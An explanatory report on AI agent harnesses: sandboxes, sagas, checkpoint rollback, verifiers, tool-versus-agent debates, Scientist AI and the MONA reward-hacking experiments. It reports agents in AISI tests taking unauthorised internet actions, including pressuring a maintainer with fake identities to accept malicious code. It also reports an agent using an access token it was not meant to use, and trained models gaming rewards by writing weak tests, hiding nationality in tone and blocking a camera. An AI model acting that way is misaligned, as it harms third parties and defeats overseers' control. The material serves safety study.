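The tests at AISI didn't involve an escape either. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from its other systems. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting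 harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't clean estimates of each model's tendencies, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the software site GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Resetting a sandbox doesn't remove anything an agent has posted on somebody else's website.

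AISI's explanation is similar to OpenAI's, that the agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task, but agents misbehaved in other runs where the intended solution was available. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet this way. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. It is now adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

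The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

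It isn't clear whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it covers models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October.

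### Applying the chosen result

Even if nothing leaks out of the sandbox, someone has to transfer the successful attempt to the live system. For a software patch, a developer can copy the changed files, but copying doesn't work for the refund. If the harness copied the sandbox's database over the live one, the shop's records would show a $40 refund, but the payment company would not have sent any money. The harness has to repeat the actions with the real services.

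The harness could ask the agent to repeat what it did in the copy, but the model would write new requests, which might contain a mistake that the tested ones didn't. Sending the recorded requests avoids this, but some of their contents may be valid only in the copy. If the tested email quotes a reference number that the payment company's stand-in invented, the harness must replace it with the company's real number before sending.

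The live system may also have changed since the harness copied it. Suppose a disputed account changes at random, once every ten hours on average, and the sandbox trials take half an hour. The chance that the account changes during the trials is 1 − *e*^(−0.05), or about 5 percent. If a colleague refunded charge 1182 during that time, refunding charge 1183 gives the customer a second $40, even though the refund worked correctly in the sandbox.

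Databases have a standard defence against acting on an outdated copy. The harness notes the account's version number when it copies the account, and the live database accepts the change only if the number is still the same. If it isn't, the harness makes a new copy and starts again. But the check covers only the shop's own records. The payment company keeps separate records, and a customer's bank could reverse a charge just after the shop's database has confirmed that nothing has changed.

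The transfer to the live system can also stop halfway. The payment company may carry out the refund just before the mail server goes down, leaving the live system in a state that never occurred in the successful trial. The harness then has to deal with the uncertainties of any live action, including timeouts that leave it unclear whether a request took effect.

### Sagas

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle long jobs that may stop partway, which they called a *saga*. A developer divides the job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and writes a compensating action for each step that might need one, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

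*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The job therefore either finishes or ends with each completed step compensated. For example, if a travel booking system reserves a hotel but then finds no available flight, it can automatically compensate by cancelling the hotel.

Compensation doesn't return the world to its earlier state. Other people can see and act on the intermediate steps, so another guest may have been turned away while the hotel room was reserved. A compensating action can also fail, and the system then has to keep retrying it. The action therefore needs to be idempotent, so that a repeated cancellation doesn't cancel something else. Some steps, such as sending an email that discloses private information, have no adequate compensation.

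Developers can reduce the damage by choosing the order of the steps. If the refund agent sends the email first and the refund then fails, the customer has a false promise in writing. Issuing the refund first is safer, because if the email fails, the customer still has the right amount of money and the harness can try the email again. Developers therefore usually leave the step that is hardest to reverse until the end, after everything that might fail.

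A saga starts compensating when a step reports failure, so it is a poor defence against an agent's mistaken decisions. If the agent refunds both charges, the payment company replies "accepted" twice and the job appears finished. A verifier would have to notice the extra refund before any compensation could start. The harness also needs a list of completed actions, and Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released.

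### Rewinding the agent without rewinding the bank

Many agent frameworks can save a *checkpoint*, a record of the agent's text and other internal state, and return to it after a crash or a mistake. This is quick, and it works well if the agent has only been reading and reasoning. But a checkpoint may already contain the mistake. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was two thirds of the run. Removing the error can therefore mean rewinding past many actions, some of which may have affected outside systems.

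According to the same language-model annotation, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent is rewound after spending money. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent invents a reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests, and completes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls, and the service's faulty reply makes the agent crash. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends $500 again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

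The reference number is an idempotency key, and such keys prevented nearly all duplicates in Li's experiments when agents used them. The agents in those experiments could still read the original key in their text when they retried, and they almost always reused it. In this case, the agent created the key after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. The restore also left no record of a timeout or error that would prompt the agent to check for an earlier transfer, so it believes it is sending the money for the first time.

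Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. The test was small and used one model, with the checkpoint placed just before the transfer. Ten duplicates in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. But even a careful model could make this mistake, because the restore removes the information it would need to avoid it.

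Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval for an agent to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval, then directs it to delete another customer's data. In tests with a simulated approval service, both attempts at this succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. Rewinding the agent erases its memory of using the approval but leaves the service's list intact.

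Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They collected at least 45 reports of related problems from users and developers, including duplicate emails and charges. The reports don't show how often such failures happen, and many describe failures with causes other than a restored checkpoint, such as a framework calling a tool twice after a user approves the call. Google warns in its agent framework's documentation that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside the session.

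Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found much more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to correcting or recovering it. They describe rollback as the rarest capability in the memory cycle. They also argue that outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, should remain traceable to the internal record that authorised them. Without that link, an operator who finds a bad entry in an agent's memory can delete it but can't tell which purchases it caused.

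Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. The log isn't part of the checkpoint, so it survives when the framework rewinds the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times. If the request means the same as one already carried out, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without sending the request again. For the transfer to Bob, the agent would receive the bank's original confirmation. If the request differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent when a request relies on an approval that has already been used.

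Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but haven't yet implemented or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge requests or be deceived. Some requests would be hard for any judge to classify. If a shop owes a customer $40 for each of two orders, and the agent crashes after the first refund, the second may look like a repeat. ACRFence would then return the confirmation of the first refund, and the agent would wrongly report that it had paid both. Order numbers would distinguish the two refunds only if the agent included them in its requests.

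## Whether choosing on predictions is safer

A double refund costs the shop nothing if the harness discards it as a draft or resets it in a sandbox, so choosing before acting looks safer than retrying in the live billing system. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Searching for a good attempt does harm only through the actions that the agent executes.
2. An agent that chooses on predicted outcomes executes fewer bad actions.
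3. The verifier's mistakes aren't concentrated on the most harmful actions.

All of this is roughly true for routine, reversible work with a decent verifier. For other work, the premises need changing, and the premise about the verifier's mistakes is the weakest.

### Harm without execution

A refund request that has been written but not submitted can't take money from anyone. In most apparent exceptions, either something actually ran, as in the containment incidents of 2026, or someone read the draft, as when a draft email discloses a secret to its reviewer.

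Predictions can also do harm once people hear them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an election forecast that influences the result. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, so accuracy doesn't settle which one to publish, and picking a forecast also means picking an outcome. A shop could face a small version of this problem if a verifier predicts that a customer will dispute a charge and the shop freezes the account as a precaution. The customer may then dispute the charge because of the freeze, which would make the prediction look accurate.

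Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a predictor for forecasts about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence, then having a second copy check whether releasing the answer would do harm. This treats releasing a prediction as an action, and with that change the premise holds.

### Fewer failures per attempt

In the earlier example, half of all attempts were correct, compared with 9/11 of those the verifier accepted. Executing only the accepted attempts therefore lowers the failure rate per executed attempt from 50 to 18 percent.

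But if the harness responds to each failure by making new predictions and sending another candidate, the agent is still retrying in the live environment. It causes two failures for every nine tasks it completes, compared with nine without a verifier. That is 4.5 times fewer failures per completed task, but giving the agent 4.5 times as much work would produce as many failures as before.

Live retrying also corrects errors that a verifier can keep making. When the payment company refuses to refund charge 1183 because the customer has disputed it, the agent learns about the dispute. A verifier that doesn't account for disputes will approve the next such refund too, unless somebody compares its predictions with the results. Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was criticizing the idea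 of launching a superintelligent AI based on an untested theory, but smaller plans also fail this way, as many did in the Diplomacy experiment.

A harness can keep most of this feedback without trying everything live. It can act on the best-looking candidate, record what happens, and use the record to improve the verifier. Karnofsky proposed something similar for an AI that needs more data. At first the AI would only recommend what to collect, and people would drop particular review steps once those steps were clearly working as intended. But the harness's record will include only attempts that the verifier approved, so it won't show whether the verifier is wrongly rejecting a whole class of good refunds.

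### Where the verifier's mistakes fall

A verifier can prevent most failures but none of the worst ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 would cause severe harm, such as deleting the billing records, and the verifier accepts all of these. Among the rest, it accepts 90 percent of the correct candidates and 20 percent of the wrong ones, as before.

| Candidate | Number per 100 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
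| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong, with minor harm | 49 | 9.8 |
| Wrong, with severe harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of executed attempts that fail drops from 50 to 19 percent, but the share that fail severely rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 56 because the verifier has removed many of the other candidates. If the agent retries until it succeeds, severe failures rise slightly, from 1 per 50 completed tasks to 1 per 45, because the verifier also rejects some correct attempts and the harness has to draw more candidates.

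The assumption that the verifier misses every severe case is extreme, but a learned verifier probably does worst on severe cases, because it has the least data on rare, irreversible harm. If a certain disaster happens once in 10,000 attempts, a training set of 20,000 attempts contains two examples on average, and about 14 percent of such sets contain none. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, since a search favours candidates that the verifier overrates.

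A live retry loop has no better information, because it reveals the effect of deleting the billing records only by deleting them. In the example, it caused nearly as many severe failures without a verifier as with one. The added danger is that people at a shop whose failure rate falls from 50 to 19 percent may conclude that severe failures have become rarer too, and stop making backups.

A harness also doesn't need a record of an action going wrong to classify it as irreversible. A rule can send every deletion to an employee, regardless of the verifier's score. The reversibility gate that Kang and colleagues tested works this way.

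Bengio and colleagues address a different weakness, overconfidence. Several explanations often fit the training data equally well, and ordinary training can settle on one arbitrarily. The verifier described earlier approves a full refund for a customer who kept the goods because it has learned that full refunds end well. The shop's records fit equally well with the theory that full refunds end well only after a return. If the verifier gave both theories equal weight, it would estimate a 50 percent chance of a loss, and a harness with a 5 percent limit would block the refund. The paper calls plans that look good only inside an overconfident model "false treasures". Averaging over theories helps only if at least one theory with appreciable weight includes the danger.

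### Tools that recommend and agents that act

Another claim is that a system that chooses on predictions is less *agentic*, meaning that it does less to pursue outcomes on its own. This dispute is older than language-model agents. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted agents with tools such as Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

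In this account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data, so predicting outcomes doesn't distinguish them. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. By that test, a harness that scores ten refund drafts and sends the best one is an agent, but it would be a tool if it only showed the drafts and scores to an employee.

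*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) quotes Karnofsky's sketch of a tool AI, written as a short computer program. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it, and keeps the action with the highest score. This is best-of-n with a world model. The last line reports the chosen action, and changing "report" to "execute" would turn the tool into an agent without changing the search.

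Yudkowsky objects that even reporting is hard to make safe. People often can't check the report. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, and a biologist may not be able to check that a proposed protein will fold as the program predicts. If designers score plans partly by how people will react to them, the search will favour plans that produce the desired reaction. A harness that ranks refund drafts by an employee's predicted approval could favour drafts that leave out the second refund.

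A search can return a misleading draft without any intent to mislead if the model sometimes writes one and the verifier scores it higher than the other drafts. Karnofsky argued that there is no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a tool without goals of its own. That is a good answer for route planning, but it doesn't address misleading drafts produced without intent.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents anyway. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed. Human checking may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, players once won by choosing well among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, Branwen writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing team's human,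 including misclicks.

Route-planning software also affects the world. Thousands of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it predicts, sometimes for the worse. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan it can recommend may be to let it act.

These arguments are more about what people will build than about whether a tool is safer while it remains a tool. An employee who still reads the drafts can catch a double refund, but Branwen argues that the employee will read fewer drafts as they improve.

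### Optimization without training

Choosing by predicted outcome still optimizes for outcomes, even though no weights change. Demski calls this selection. Suppose the model proposes using somebody else's access token in one draft out of 500. An agent that executes its only draft will use the token in 0.2 percent of tasks. If the harness draws 1,000 independent drafts from the same model, and the verifier ranks that plan highest because it would work, the harness will use the token in 86 percent of tasks. Discarding the other drafts has a similar effect to training by reward, which would have made the plan more likely by changing the weights.

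Choosing on predictions could be safer because it can change which plans are selected. A live retry loop keeps whatever works. The PocketOS agent found a token that worked, and the loop had no check for whether the company's founder wanted it used. A harness that scores proposals beforehand can include that check, so it can select plans by what the founder wants instead of what the cloud provider allows. But it has to be designed to do this, since a verifier trained to predict whether a command will succeed would have approved the token.

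Choosing on predictions also lets people read the selected plan before it runs. Live trials don't allow this, because a plan has to run before it can be selected. Someone may read the one selected plan even if nobody would read all 1,000 drafts.

The two methods also differ in which routes to success they discover. An agent that tries actions live can stumble on a route that nobody expected to work. A harness that chooses on predictions never tries that route if the verifier predicts it will fail and scores it low. This blocks some ways of cheating, but also some good ideas.

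### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose building the predictor separately and giving it no goals. They describe agency as having three parts: intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control risks that concern them. Their *Scientist AI* keeps the intelligence but can only answer questions, by estimating the probability that a statement is true, and it retains no memory between them.

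One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent. The agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would do harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and the harness blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch, and recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

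The paper concedes that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then executing the answers. A best-of-n harness does nearly the same thing. A predictor may therefore have no goals while the system built around it pursues one, so whether "the AI" is agentic depends on whether the term refers to the predictor or the whole system.

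*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes *consequence-invariant* training its central requirement. Developers may not reward a predictor, or choose among versions of it, because of what happened after people used its predictions. They may record those events as ordinary data for a later training run. The software around the predictor may also use predicted consequences to decide what to do, as long as its criteria are explicit and people audit them.

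Suppose a shop tests two verifiers and keeps the one whose approved refunds lead to fewer complaints. That verifier might be more accurate, or it might approve overpayments, which few customers complain about. Repeated over many versions, this selection would favour verifiers that steer the shop towards refunds customers don't complain about.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

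probability ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that *R* is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of missing the danger of each step, independently of the others. It would miss all 20 about once in 10²⁰ cases. They expect *C* to be small as well, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, but the proof assumes this.

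The double refund would take only one error, as the PocketOS deletion did. The proof addresses a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, as if it had a hidden goal. It explicitly leaves out errors caused by too little data, and the safety of agents built on the predictor. So even if every assumption holds, the proof doesn't solve the problem of rare, irreversible harms.

### MONA

The closest thing to an experimental test is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It compares agents trained on an overseer's forecast of how useful each action would be with agents trained on what happened later. The method changes the model's weights during training, unlike a harness that chooses among candidates at run time.

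Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it, including the rewards for later steps. MONA rewards an action *a* in a situation *s* only by

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An action gets no credit for a later success that the overseer didn't foresee. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want.

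The researchers built three environments where such hacking pays, and gave both methods the same feedback at each step.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward when it passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests.
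- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
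- **Moving boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

In the loan task, the monitor that penalized mentions of nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The researchers once accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone.

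Another loan experiment bears most directly on choosing by predictions. The researchers kept the short-sighted training but replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the score for that decision became the approval. Once approval depended on observed results, short-sighted training no longer prevented the hacking. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality.

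Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. The next safest is to predict how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Running the agent's whole plan in an accurate simulator gives up most of the benefit, and using results from the real environment recreates ordinary training.

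A trial in a sandbox is much better than a live one at preventing side effects, but the two are nearly the same at keeping an agent to methods that its overseer understands, because both reward whatever works. A verifier that reads only the proposal protects better against unforeseen methods, but it will miss facts that a trial would have revealed. Liang and colleagues instead proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes before they judge an answer, so that they don't reward a model for flattering them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't fix flattery, which takes only a single step, but think other methods should deal with it.

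The MONA agent can still benefit from misleading its overseer about the current step. It can also cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that just contains the expected answers. It will also miss good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, such as "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which experts first thought was a blunder. Because of this drawback, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025.

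The results also depend on a good overseer. In the original data for the box game, a neural network with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of games, and one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested weaker overseers by replacing the perfect approval with small learned models.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
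|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent mostly failed at the task and so had little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to cheat.

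These experiments suggest that it matters how a verifier scores candidates, though none of them tested a harness that draws many candidates from a fixed model. If the verifier scores a complete plan by its predicted final result, a plan to write easy tests and then pass them can score highest. Scoring each step by whether an overseer would see why it is useful is closer to what MONA rewards.

### A decision rule

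How many failures a shop should tolerate depends on what they cost. Suppose a success is worth *V* and each failed live attempt costs *H*. As before, executed attempts succeed half the time without a verifier and 9/11 of the time with one. Assume that attempts are independent, that rejected candidates cost nothing, and that a failure doesn't make the next attempt harder.

An agent that retries without a verifier fails once, on average, before it succeeds, so the task is worth *V* − *H*. One attempt with the verifier is worth 9*V*/11 − 2*H*/11. Retrying with the verifier until an attempt succeeds is worth *V* − 2*H*/9. The table gives these values as multiples of *V*, and doing nothing is worth 0.

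| Cost of a failure | Unfiltered retrying | One filtered attempt | Filtered retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*V* | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.5*V* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 2*V* | −1.00 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 5*V* | −4.00 | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Unfiltered retrying beats a single filtered attempt only if *H* is below 2*V*/9. *H* might be that low for a search query that takes a second to repeat. Filtered retrying always beats unfiltered retrying here because the calculation subtracts nothing for running the verifier. If it did, filtering would still be worthwhile as long as the amount subtracted was less than 7*H*/9 per completed task.

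Retrying after a filtered failure is worthwhile only if *H* is below 4.5*V*. This is the same limit as for a first attempt, because when attempts are independent, a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. If a correct refund is worth $3 of an employee's time and a wrong one costs $40, *H* is about 13*V*, which is over the limit. But cutting the verifier's false-positive rate from 20 to 2 percent would raise the limit to 45*V*.

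Correlated errors lower the limit on *H* for a retry. Suppose that on 8 tasks in 11 the verifier accepts only correct attempts, and that on the other 3 only a third of the accepted attempts are correct. The first accepted attempt still succeeds 9/11 of the time. But a failure means the task is one of those 3, so the next accepted attempt will probably fail too. A retry is then worthwhile only if *H* is below 0.5*V*, a ninth of the earlier limit. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, a retry is never worthwhile.

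The rule also fails when one failure can be catastrophic. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 cost *V* and the other costs 10,000*V*. The average cost is about 11*V*, so the agent shouldn't act. But a shop that estimates *H* from its first 100 failures has a 90 percent chance of having seen only ordinary ones. In that case it will estimate *H* at *V* and let the agent retry, and with the verifier in place it can expect a catastrophe about once in 4,500 completed tasks. If that failure puts the shop out of business, the formula for retrying no longer applies, because there won't be another attempt. The shop has to identify such actions by what they could destroy and keep them out of the retry loop, whatever the average cost.
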